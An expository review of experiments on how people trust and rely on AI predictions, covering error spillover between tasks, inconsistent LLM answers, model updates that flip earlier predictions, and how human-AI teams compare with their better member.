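Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that when beliefs carry over, they can also change what people do. Their 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind. A hint about which numbers mattered made one crop easy. For each crop, participants could use their own prediction or delegate it to an AI. They had already seen 20 examples of the AI's predictions and a separate graph of its errors for each crop.

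Participants delegated 46% of their predictions for the easy crop when the AI was as accurate as possible on both crops. They delegated 35% when it made systematic errors on the hard crop, although its accuracy on the easy crop hadn't changed. In versions where chance caused rare but large errors instead of small constant ones, delegation fell from 52% to 41%. Participants violated choice independence, the economic principle that a choice about one task shouldn't depend on performance in an unrelated one.

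Participants should have delegated every prediction for the easy crop, because the AI's average error was about 3 units and theirs was about 8 or 9. Spillover therefore added 11 points of under-reliance to the roughly 50 points that would have existed without it. Improving the AI on the hard crop would have recovered only a small part of what participants lost by not using the AI.

But in the reverse test, when the AI made errors on the easy crop, participants sometimes delegated more of their predictions for the hard one. If people kept a single tally of the AI's errors, those errors should have lowered their trust on both crops. Perhaps they divided the work, keeping the crop they could handle and giving the AI the other. A doctor who sees a model fail on patients she can assess herself might likewise rely on it more for the rest.

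Spillover has also appeared with a real language model. *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which people wrote charity advertisements with an AI assistant. Those who first used it in Spanish, where it was weaker, used it less when they moved on to English. The advertisements were about as persuasive either way.

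### What people notice about the case in front of them

The doctor uses her model for one task and has to tell its good predictions from its bad ones, so spillover between tasks is only part of the question. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) studied 245 people who used an AI's advice to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. It modeled each person's trust as low, medium or high, and allowed that level to change after every case.

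What happened on the previous case was a better predictor of whether a participant would accept the AI's advice than details of the current case, such as the job and education of the person it described. Participants seem to have kept a single tally of the AI's performance, weighted heavily toward recent results. But each participant saw only 20 cases, and the AI was wrong on five. Even an attentive person would have had trouble learning from five errors where it failed.

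People also don't seem to distinguish strongly between errors on easy and hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants saw an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of either easier or harder diagrams. They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If users had formed detailed expectations, errors on easy diagrams should have surprised them more. The paper calls for experiments that vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors.

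People can learn to use information about individual cases if it is simple enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants an AI's answers and its reported confidence in each, and asked them whether each answer was right. The AI was right half of the time, and its confidence was the only useful clue. Over 50 rounds with an overconfident AI, participants went from correctly judging 55% of its answers in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Participants learned about as well with an underconfident AI.

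Li and Steyvers explain this with a formula that combines overall trust with trust in the individual case. If c is the AI's reported confidence and v is the chance the participant gives it of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. After each round, both change according to how wrong her expectation was.

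With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. These averages imply that the perceived chance of an answer being right fell from about 70% to 32% when the AI gave it with 60% confidence, and rose from about 86% to 99% when the AI gave it with 90% confidence. The AI was almost always wrong at 60% and right at 90%. People can therefore use an AI better even as their baseline trust in it falls, if they also get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

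People found it much harder to learn a pattern that contradicted what they already believed. In another version of the experiment, where the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. All participants got immediate feedback and had no way to judge the answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a doctor would combine the AI's confidence with her own opinion.

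People may also fail to notice how little they know about a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 participants how a program labeled the mood of 20 restaurant reviews, then asked them to predict its labels for new reviews. For some participants, the program added random noise to the scores it gave words. These participants predicted its labels less accurately, but they felt just as able to predict them, and the noise had no significant effect on their trust. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, instability can't lower trust by making a user's mental model wrong if she doesn't realize that it is wrong.

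Participants who trusted the program more were worse at predicting its labels. The program had mislabeled ten of the 20 reviews, and those who trusted it may have missed its errors, so the result doesn't show that trust made them worse. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants felt they understood the program because they could judge the mood of a review themselves. Doctors might make the same mistake and assume that the patients they find easy are also easy for a model.

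### What would settle the question for experts

Few of these participants were experts in the task, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert quiz players working with 16 AI agents. In 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer, the players missed 3.9% of the opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%. They could judge many answers from their own knowledge, so they may not have needed to know where each AI was weak. If doctors work the same way, an update would do less harm, because their decisions would depend less on what they had learned about the old model.

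Experts are less likely to learn where a model is right when they can't check its answers. Biswas and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people judged an AI on unfamiliar material by how well it had done on familiar material. A doctor might likewise lose trust in good predictions about a rare disease after seeing errors on a common one.

Too little research exists to settle this question, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors. A hospital group could test it when updating a model already in use. It would first run both versions on past records to find groups of patients on whom the new model does worse and groups whose predictions don't change. It would then install the update at randomly chosen hospitals and delay it at the others, while doctors at all of them continued to learn outcomes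 at the usual pace.

The key measurement is the drop in acceptance for patients whose predictions didn't change, divided by the drop for patients for whom the model got worse. This ratio would be about 1 for a doctor who keeps one tally and 0 for a doctor who keeps separate tallies. In the worked example, carrying over 30% of a failure's weight gives a ratio of about 0.4. The researchers would also need to compare errors in a recognizable group with the same number of scattered errors. They could do this safely with archived records, since nobody should give doctors a deliberately worse model for treating real patients.

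Such a study would have to be large. If doctors normally accept 80% of predictions, the usual rule of thumb is that detecting a five-point fall in acceptance on the unchanged patients takes about 1,000 decisions with each version. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. With 50 decisions per doctor and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each version would need about 6,000 decisions, or 120 doctors. Measuring each doctor's acceptance before the update would reduce the number needed, because researchers could compare each doctor's behavior before and after.

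## Do inconsistent predictions make people accept fewer of them?

Nobody has run such a trial yet, so the evidence comes mainly from online experiments with members of the public. Only a few of these show participants inconsistent output. Many more show a model making errors, which can lower trust whether or not the model was previously right on similar cases. Some researchers count how often people accept the model's answers and others ask how much they trust it, and the two measures don't always change together.

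### Conflicting answers side by side

The most direct test comes from Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three passages from a fictional AI assistant, and then answered again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, so some participants read passages that agreed and others read passages that contradicted each other. Lee and colleagues adapted the passages from answers ChatGPT gave in 2023 and edited them so that the supporting details matched.

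Participants rated the AI as less capable when its passages conflicted. The estimated effect is −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.09). Lee and colleagues give the unit as standard deviations, which would make the effect small, but measuring it that precisely would normally take thousands of participants. The figures make more sense if the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The effect would then be fairly large, about one point on the seven-point scale participants used.

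Lee and colleagues also measured acceptance in the experiment by counting how many participants whose first answer differed from the AI's then adopted the AI's answer. When three passages disagreed, they treated the majority answer as the AI's. They left out people who read two conflicting passages, because there was no majority. This table sums their figures.

| Participants who switched to the AI's answer | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
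|---|---|---|
| Passages agreed, or there was only one | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Passages conflicted | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Overall, 95% of participants switched when they saw no conflict, and 70% switched when they saw one. The drop was about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, so participants relied on the AI less without getting better at telling when to rely on it.

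The 24-point drop may overstate the effect on trust. The group that saw no conflict includes people who read only one or two passages. Among those who read three, 19 of 21 switched when all three agreed and 38 of 54 switched when they didn't, a gap that could be due to chance. Also, someone who had guessed Germany might keep her answer because one of the three passages named Germany too, even if she trusted the AI as much as before. One participant who read two conflicting passages gave this kind of reason.

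Conflict between passages may have made people read more carefully. Participants answered three questions about the passages' topic, and average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. But people scored higher when more of their passages were correct. After adjusting for this, Lee and colleagues found that conflict raised scores, by about 13 percentage points if these figures also run from 0 to 1. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. Some participants wrote that the disagreement made them stop and think about the text.

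People may also think less of an AI that offers several answers, even when the answers agree. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate AIs of different accuracy. Even at a simulated accuracy of 98%, when the passages would seldom conflict, participants who read three passages rated the AI lower than those who read one. Lee and colleagues warn that people might then fail to rely on a very capable AI.

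### Contradictions that readers can miss

A contradiction inside a single answer is easier to miss than two passages on the same screen that name different countries.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight obscure factual questions each. Every question came with an answer from a fictional language model, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. They didn't deliberately vary consistency, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million.

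Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation, 70% of those with a contradictory one, and about 73% of those with no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of giving an explanation.

Either few people noticed the contradictions or noticing them made little difference. If everyone who noticed one had rejected the answer, a drop in acceptance from 83% to 70% would mean that only about 16% of readers noticed. If noticing only halved the chance of acceptance, about a third noticed. These explanations were under 180 words and required no special knowledge, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the problem. They add that a contradiction in a long or technical answer may have little or no effect.

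The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency, because participants may have found the three wrong answers with contradictory explanations less plausible anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment also can't show whether people would reject a right answer because of a flaw in its explanation.

Links to sources affected acceptance more selectively than the conflicting passages in *One vs. Many*. When there was no explanation, adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67% to 73%, although the rise alone could be due to chance. Readers can use a source to find out which answer is right, but they can learn from a contradiction only that something is wrong. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

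Kim and colleagues had also watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. A few saw it change its answer, which is closer to what users experience when a model becomes unstable. One participant reported trusting ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Another asked whether Tesla launched its first car before Dropbox was founded, and ChatGPT first dated the launch to 2008 and later to 2006. This inconsistency led the participant to ask three more rounds of questions and reach the right answer.

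Such changes of mind were rare. Participants did each task twice, the second time with suggestions for follow-up questions, and gave the same final answer both times in 44 of 47 tasks. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer, although language models can repeat errors too.

### Same predictions, different reasons

An update can also change a model's explanations without changing its predictions. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied this in three experiments with 361, 394 and 412 participants. In the first, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in the other two, whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person made 15 decisions with one model, was told of an update, and made 15 more.

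For each case, the model gave a prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it. After the update, all groups within an experiment got the same predictions. One group saw the features that the old model would have highlighted. For another group, about half of the highlighted features were different, and for a third group, nearly all were.

Wang and Yin measured acceptance as the share of cases on which a participant's final judgment matched the model's. They found no reliable evidence in any experiment that acceptance depended on how much the explanations had changed. They had made the changes unusually obvious, so they think the subtler changes in real updates are also unlikely to affect acceptance.

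Stated trust did change in the loan experiments, where participants had their own ideas about which features matter. In one, the old model highlighted features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month of the loan. When the new model highlighted features such as income instead, trust rose by 0.27 standard deviations more than in the group whose explanations stayed the same. When the switch went the other way, trust fell by 0.20 standard deviations relative to that group. Both estimates are only just compatible with no effect. But among participants who had learned how the old model worked, the rise and the fall were both 0.52 standard deviations, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

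The effect of a change on trust therefore depended on whether the new explanations made sense to the user. Participants who perceived a larger change also tended to think the model had become more accurate, although nobody told them how often it was right. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect a new version to be better, as advertisers of other products claim. A user with this expectation may at first see a changed prediction as a sign that the model has improved.

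Most participants had learned too little about the old model for an update to contradict their expectations. Wang and Yin chose the first 15 cases so that the same three patterns recurred, then asked participants what the model would predict for each pattern. Of the 1,167 participants, 330 (28%) got all three questions right. These participants were generally better at noticing that the explanations had changed. A doctor who works with a model for a year has far more time to learn how it behaves, but the patterns in her cases are much harder to see.

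These experiments show that people can notice a change in a model and keep accepting its predictions, but not what happens when the predictions change too.

### When the model starts making errors

Most other studies vary a model's errors instead of its consistency. They are still relevant to model updates, because a user who never sees the same case twice will experience a negative flip as an error by a model that used to do well.

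In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with an AI's judgment of whether each was harmful. Participants played the role of military operators or social media moderators. The AI made either no errors or one false alarm. The false alarm was severe or mild, and came on the first image, the last one or a random one. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5, but the study didn't measure whether they accepted its judgments.

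Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in the groups assigned to mild ones. The paper reports an effect size of 0.04, meaning that severity explains about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors leave unexplained, but its test statistic implies only about 1%. The combination of severity and timing mattered more. When the error came on the last image, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild.

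In the military role, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe error on the last image than after no errors. In the social media role it was 0.55 points lower, but with about 23 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Freel and colleagues conclude that people are more forgiving when the stakes are low. This is plausible, but the lack of a significant drop isn't strong evidence that trust didn't fall.

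A negative flip resembles a late error because it comes after a run of correct predictions. But participants who saw an error on the last image rated the AI immediately afterwards, while those who saw one on the first image then saw the AI give 13 correct answers before they rated it. Users keep working after an update, and the experiment doesn't show how long the loss of trust would last.

Stated trust and behavior can also change differently over time. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. When the AI was accurate, their stated trust rose as they worked through the cases. Their trust as measured by behavior didn't decline, but it didn't clearly rise either.

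Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, measured both. They asked 150 people to judge an AI's labels for shapes and another 150 to judge its labels for animals. Some items were familiar, such as rectangles and cats, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals, so participants had to decide whether to believe the AI. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

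Participants were more likely to accept a label for an unfamiliar item if the AI had been right about the familiar item before it. The odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. A person who accepted 50% of labels after an error would accept about 62% for shapes and 61% for animals after a correct label. The regression coefficient for animals implies odds about 1.8 times as high, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a visible error can reduce acceptance of the next prediction, even when the user can't judge that prediction herself.

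When the AI's accuracy dropped to 20%, stated trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The AI's performance changed sharply, but it also made many more errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of low accuracy.

Before the last ten items, the AI sent some participants a message in which it apologized, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced an update to its model. Others got no message. Accuracy then returned to 80% for everyone. Participants who read about an update ended up trusting the AI about 0.7 points more than those who got no message, and more than participants had trusted it at the start. Apologies were also fairly effective, and denials were the least effective.

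The announcement changed trust by about as much as the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% had. Only 30 people per task saw each message, and Pareek and colleagues compared the messages by how much trust people reported, not how often they accepted predictions. Still, the results were similar in both tasks, and the announcement worked better than a promise to improve.

In this experiment, the AI did improve after the announcement. A hospital might make the same announcement about a readmission model that is more accurate overall but has begun to fail on elderly patients. If a doctor hears only that the model is new and better, she may trust it more when she should be checking more of these patients' records. The hospital would need to tell her which patients the new errors affect.

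### Inconsistency that users never see

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provide some of the best-known evidence that inconsistent advice still influences people. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it.

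They then recruited 1,851 Americans, each of whom read one of these answers before judging a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from a moral advisor.

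Krügel and colleagues analyzed the 767 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. Judgments followed the advice in both versions. In the bridge version, most participants agreed with the answer they had read, whether it argued for or against the sacrifice, even when they knew that ChatGPT had written it. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the judgments participants thought they would have made also differed according to the advice they had read, so they underestimated its influence.

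Each participant read a single answer, which took a clear position and gave reasons for it. Participants would have needed a second answer to discover that ChatGPT could just as easily have argued the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that hidden inconsistency doesn't protect people from arbitrary advice, but it didn't test how people react to advice they know is inconsistent.

Admissions officers in the 2026 university experiment also had no reason to trust a score less when another model would have given a different one, because they never saw that model.

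In *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Krügel and colleagues wrote that we shouldn't count on users to discover ChatGPT's inconsistency by talking to it repeatedly. In the published version, they recommend teaching people about the limits of AI, for example by encouraging them to ask for arguments on the other side. Most of the current models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested are more consistent, but as inconsistency becomes rarer, users also have fewer chances to learn that it can happen.

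A follow-up supports the finding that a single answer can be persuasive. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. Advice from ChatGPT influenced moral and other decisions about as much as advice from an expert did. It had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, but this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

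People using a released product may not know that its model has changed, so they may not look for inconsistent predictions. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) notes that guidelines encourage developers to tell users when a model's capabilities change. But developers often release updates silently or with little explanation, because thorough testing in every specialized workflow can be impractical.

Even if patients did come back with the same record, a doctor would rarely see a prediction contradict an earlier one. The update in the readmission example changed 7% of predictions, so if the model assessed 50 typical patients both before and after it, the prediction would change for three or four of them. Only one of these changes would be a negative flip, and the doctor would have to remember the old model's prediction to notice it.

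A user who learns whether a model's predictions were right is more likely to notice its errors than its inconsistency, so the experiments by Pareek and Freel are a better guide to her behavior than an experiment with conflicting passages. An experiment with conflicting passages is a closer match for someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice.

Neither kind of experiment isolates the effect of a negative flip. As of 2026, few experiments reverse a prediction people have already seen. Bansal and colleagues updated the AI partway through their defect game, but they were mainly concerned with how much players earned.

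A clean test would have to change the predictions without changing the number of errors. Two groups could work through 100 cases with a model that is wrong on ten of them, learn the outcomes, and then see the same 100 cases again. The model would repeat its ten errors for one group, while for the other it would correct those ten and get ten others wrong. Both groups would then receive predictions on new cases. If the second group accepted fewer of them, the changes would have caused the difference, because both groups had seen equally accurate models. Repeating the test with the old prediction displayed beside the new one would show how much of the effect depends on users noticing the change.

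## Does lower acceptance leave the team worse off?

Lower acceptance matters to a hospital only if it leads to worse decisions or more work. Few experiments have measured either after an update. The best-known result comes from the defect game, in which Bansal and colleagues changed the AI while people were playing.

### An update halfway through the game

Players labeled 150 objects. For the first 75, the AI, called Marvin, was right 80% of the time and failed on objects that met two conditions, such as blue squares. An update then raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the description of its errors stayed the same. For another, the update was compatible because it only added a third condition, so Marvin might now fail just on small blue squares. For the last group, the new description also had three conditions, but it covered objects that Marvin used to get right. Bansal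 and colleagues compared these groups with how players did without an update.

The compatible update improved the team's performance, but the incompatible one left the team worse off than no update would have, even though it made Marvin more accurate. Performance rose while players learned the original error boundary, leveled off, fell at the update and then leveled off again. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list them.

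*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that an update is usually followed by a substantial drop and then a gradual return to the earlier level. It adds that recovery may take longer if users can't find out what changed. But a team that only returns to its earlier level hasn't benefited from the more accurate model.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lower performance to players having to relearn where Marvin fails. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary for general readers, describes this kind of update as a violation of human trust. Players who haven't relearned where Marvin fails would accept predictions that are now wrong. Loss of trust would instead lead them to decline predictions that are still right.

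Under these payoffs, compared with a perfect player, the user loses 16 cents for every wrong prediction she accepts and misses out on 4 cents for every right one she declines. The table shows these losses for 100 objects after an update that moves all of Marvin's errors to objects she used to accept.

| | Keeps old habits | Accepts half as many, at random | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting new errors | $2.40 | $1.20 | $0 |
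| Cost of still declining predictions the update fixed | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Cost of lost trust in predictions that are still right | $0 | $1.30 | $2.60 |
| Earnings | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0 |

She earns almost nothing in all three cases, so her score can't show whether she trusted Marvin too much or too little. The first losses after an incompatible update probably come from accepting new errors, since players discover Marvin's new weaknesses by losing money on them. Lost trust could explain some of the later losses, but confirming this would require counting the right and wrong predictions that players accepted after the update.

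### Better results from a change nobody noticed

A change of model doesn't always hurt people who are unaware of it. *What Lies Beneath?* reports an experiment in which 252 people looked for more pictures of soldiers and other people photographed during the American Civil War. Each participant did eight searches, and each search used one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, chosen at random. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since the previous search only 49% of the time.

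The older model retrieved 54% of the matching photos in a benchmark test, and the newer one retrieved 76%. When the results contained a match, participants found 56% of the matches with the older model and 63% with the newer one. With either model, about 81% of the photos they chose were correct.

The paper calls the team's improvement minimal, but the 56% and 63% leave out matches that the model never retrieved. Multiplying the retrieval rates by the participants' rates suggests that the team found about 30% of all matches with the older model and 48% with the newer one. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages, but it suggests that the team benefited from much of the model's improvement. Participants also spent about 17 seconds less on each search.

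The people matching faces could compare the two faces directly, so they had little need to remember where each model was weak. They also had no time to form expectations that a change could violate. Even when they believed that the model had switched, they made about as many comparisons and took about as long. Players in the defect game could judge Marvin only by its track record. A doctor's situation is somewhere in between. She can check some predictions against a patient's record, but she can't directly see who will be readmitted.

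### After a run of confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured what happens to a team after trust in the AI is damaged. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. They won the amount they bet if they had judged correctly and lost it otherwise.

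Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. After ten questions, it gave some participants a run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earned from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
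| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | $1.18 |

The fall in bets after a single error could be due to chance. After five errors, participants still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group in the last 20 questions, although they judged the answers almost as well. More errors didn't reduce bets any further, but earnings kept falling.

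Dhuliawala and colleagues measure trust by the size of the bet. But participants could bet that the AI was wrong, so someone who completely distrusted an answer could stake the full 10 cents against it. A small bet means the participant was unsure whether the AI was right, which isn't the same as rejecting its answer.

Average earnings are roughly the average bet multiplied by the difference between the shares of correct and incorrect judgments. For the last 20 questions, this gives 5.7 cents per question with no confident errors, 4.2 cents after five and 3.9 cents after nine. Smaller bets account for more than four fifths of the drop in earnings after five errors but less than half of it after nine. The rest of the drop occurs because participants become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the team can earn less after a run of errors even if trust falls no further.

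The smaller bets cost participants money, because the AI was again as reliable as it had been before the errors. Anyone who judges correctly more than half of the time earns the most on average by betting 10 cents every time. But participants couldn't have known that the errors would stop. If the errors had continued, smaller bets would have limited the damage until participants learned to bet against the AI's confident answers.

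Every question in this experiment was new, so no prediction changed. The confident errors also made the AI less accurate for a while, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of misleading confidence either. Among model updates, it most resembles a faulty version that the developer soon withdraws.

Another group saw the AI give five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Afterwards, this group earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for the group that saw five confident errors and 5.2 cents for the control group. An update that changes how the model reports its confidence could therefore make a team less effective even if it causes no negative flips.

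Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether confident errors on one type of question reduce trust in the AI on another. They mixed trivia with math and placed the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents, or 56% as much, on the other. Participants were therefore about midway between judging the AI as a whole and judging it separately on each type. The AI hadn't become any worse on the unaffected type, so betting less there only reduced earnings.

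The average session lasted under seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction. Participants also couldn't draw on their own knowledge, because the questions had fictional premises. A doctor who can see why a prediction is plausible may regain confidence in the model sooner.

### Too little trust and too much

Restoring trust isn't always an improvement. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

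The more participants trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer when they disagreed with it, so they accepted more of its mistakes as well as more of its good advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice may do about equal harm. The doctors were right 74% of the time without the AI, and the AI was right 71% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in about 18 of 100 cases, and the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in about 21. Rejecting an extra 28% of the good advice would then mean about five fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients, and accepting an extra 18% of the bad advice would mean about four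 fewer. These figures leave out the bad advice that doctors reject when trust is low and the good advice they accept when trust is high.

Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as biases that lead to worse decisions. But they pooled answers from different people, so their results don't show how one doctor's decisions change with her trust. Moderate trust isn't necessarily best, because a doctor working with a nearly perfect AI should trust it a great deal.

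They also tested ways to counteract very low and very high trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Final decisions improved in both cases. A forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, but a message that the AI was thinking had no effect when trust was low.

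These comparisons cover only the cases where trust was low or high. The explanations may have affected which cases those were, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, if users have become wary after an update, a developer may be able to improve the users' decisions without first restoring their trust. Giving explanations on every case was less effective and made doctors' decisions worse.

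People can also reject a lot of good advice even without a model update. In an airplane-identification experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 45.1% of the general public and 44.4% of participants at West Point, the US military academy, rejected correct advice. A hospital that measures acceptance only after an update could blame the update for under-reliance that already existed.

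### How teams compare with their better member

How much a team loses when people decline predictions depends on how well those people perform without the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

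Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI, and illustrate this with two tasks from a single study.

| Correct answers | Detecting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
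|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Both together | 69% | 90% |

If people stopped using the AI, team accuracy would fall by 14 points on hotel reviews and 9 points on birds. If a developer got people to accept everything the AI suggested, accuracy would rise by 4 points on hotel reviews but fall by 17 points on birds.

The pattern has continued with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, or 0.20 worse without the most unusual results.

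These average differences don't show how often a team beats its better member. Comparing a team with its better member also sets the standard slightly too high, because chance partly determines which member does better in a given experiment. But as models improve, the AI will be better than the person in more teams. Declining its predictions at random will then make decisions worse, although a person who knows where the AI fails can still improve on its predictions.

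Teams did better relative to their better member working alone when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. If the relationship is causal, a hospital could depend less on trust by giving the model the parts of a task where it is clearly better, instead of asking a doctor to accept or reject every recommendation.

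The averages may also underestimate what experienced teams can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and participants typically saw 30 cases. Teams that received this feedback outperformed their better member by 0.12 standard deviations, while teams that didn't fell short of theirs by 0.17. Neither result is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative.

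The contrast was larger among teams that received explanations. Those that also received feedback outperformed their better member by 0.30 standard deviations, while those that received explanations alone underperformed theirs by 0.31. No experiment varied only feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain these results. But if feedback does help, an experienced team has more to lose from an update than the averages suggest, because the averages include participants who never learned where the AI was right and so had no such knowledge for an update to make obsolete.

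### Telling a loss from a correction

A hospital that sees acceptance fall after an update needs to know which predictions its doctors have stopped accepting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's responses to right and wrong AI output separately.

Suppose a user in the defect game, keeping her old habits, would accept 80 of the new model's predictions per 100 cases, and 10 of those 80 would be wrong. If she becomes more cautious and accepts only 68, the effect on the team's payoff depends on which 12 predictions she now declines.

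| Per 100 cases | Old habits | Declines 8 right and 4 wrong | Declines 11 right and 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 70 | 62 | 59 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Acceptance | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Earnings | $1.20 | $1.52 | $0.92 |

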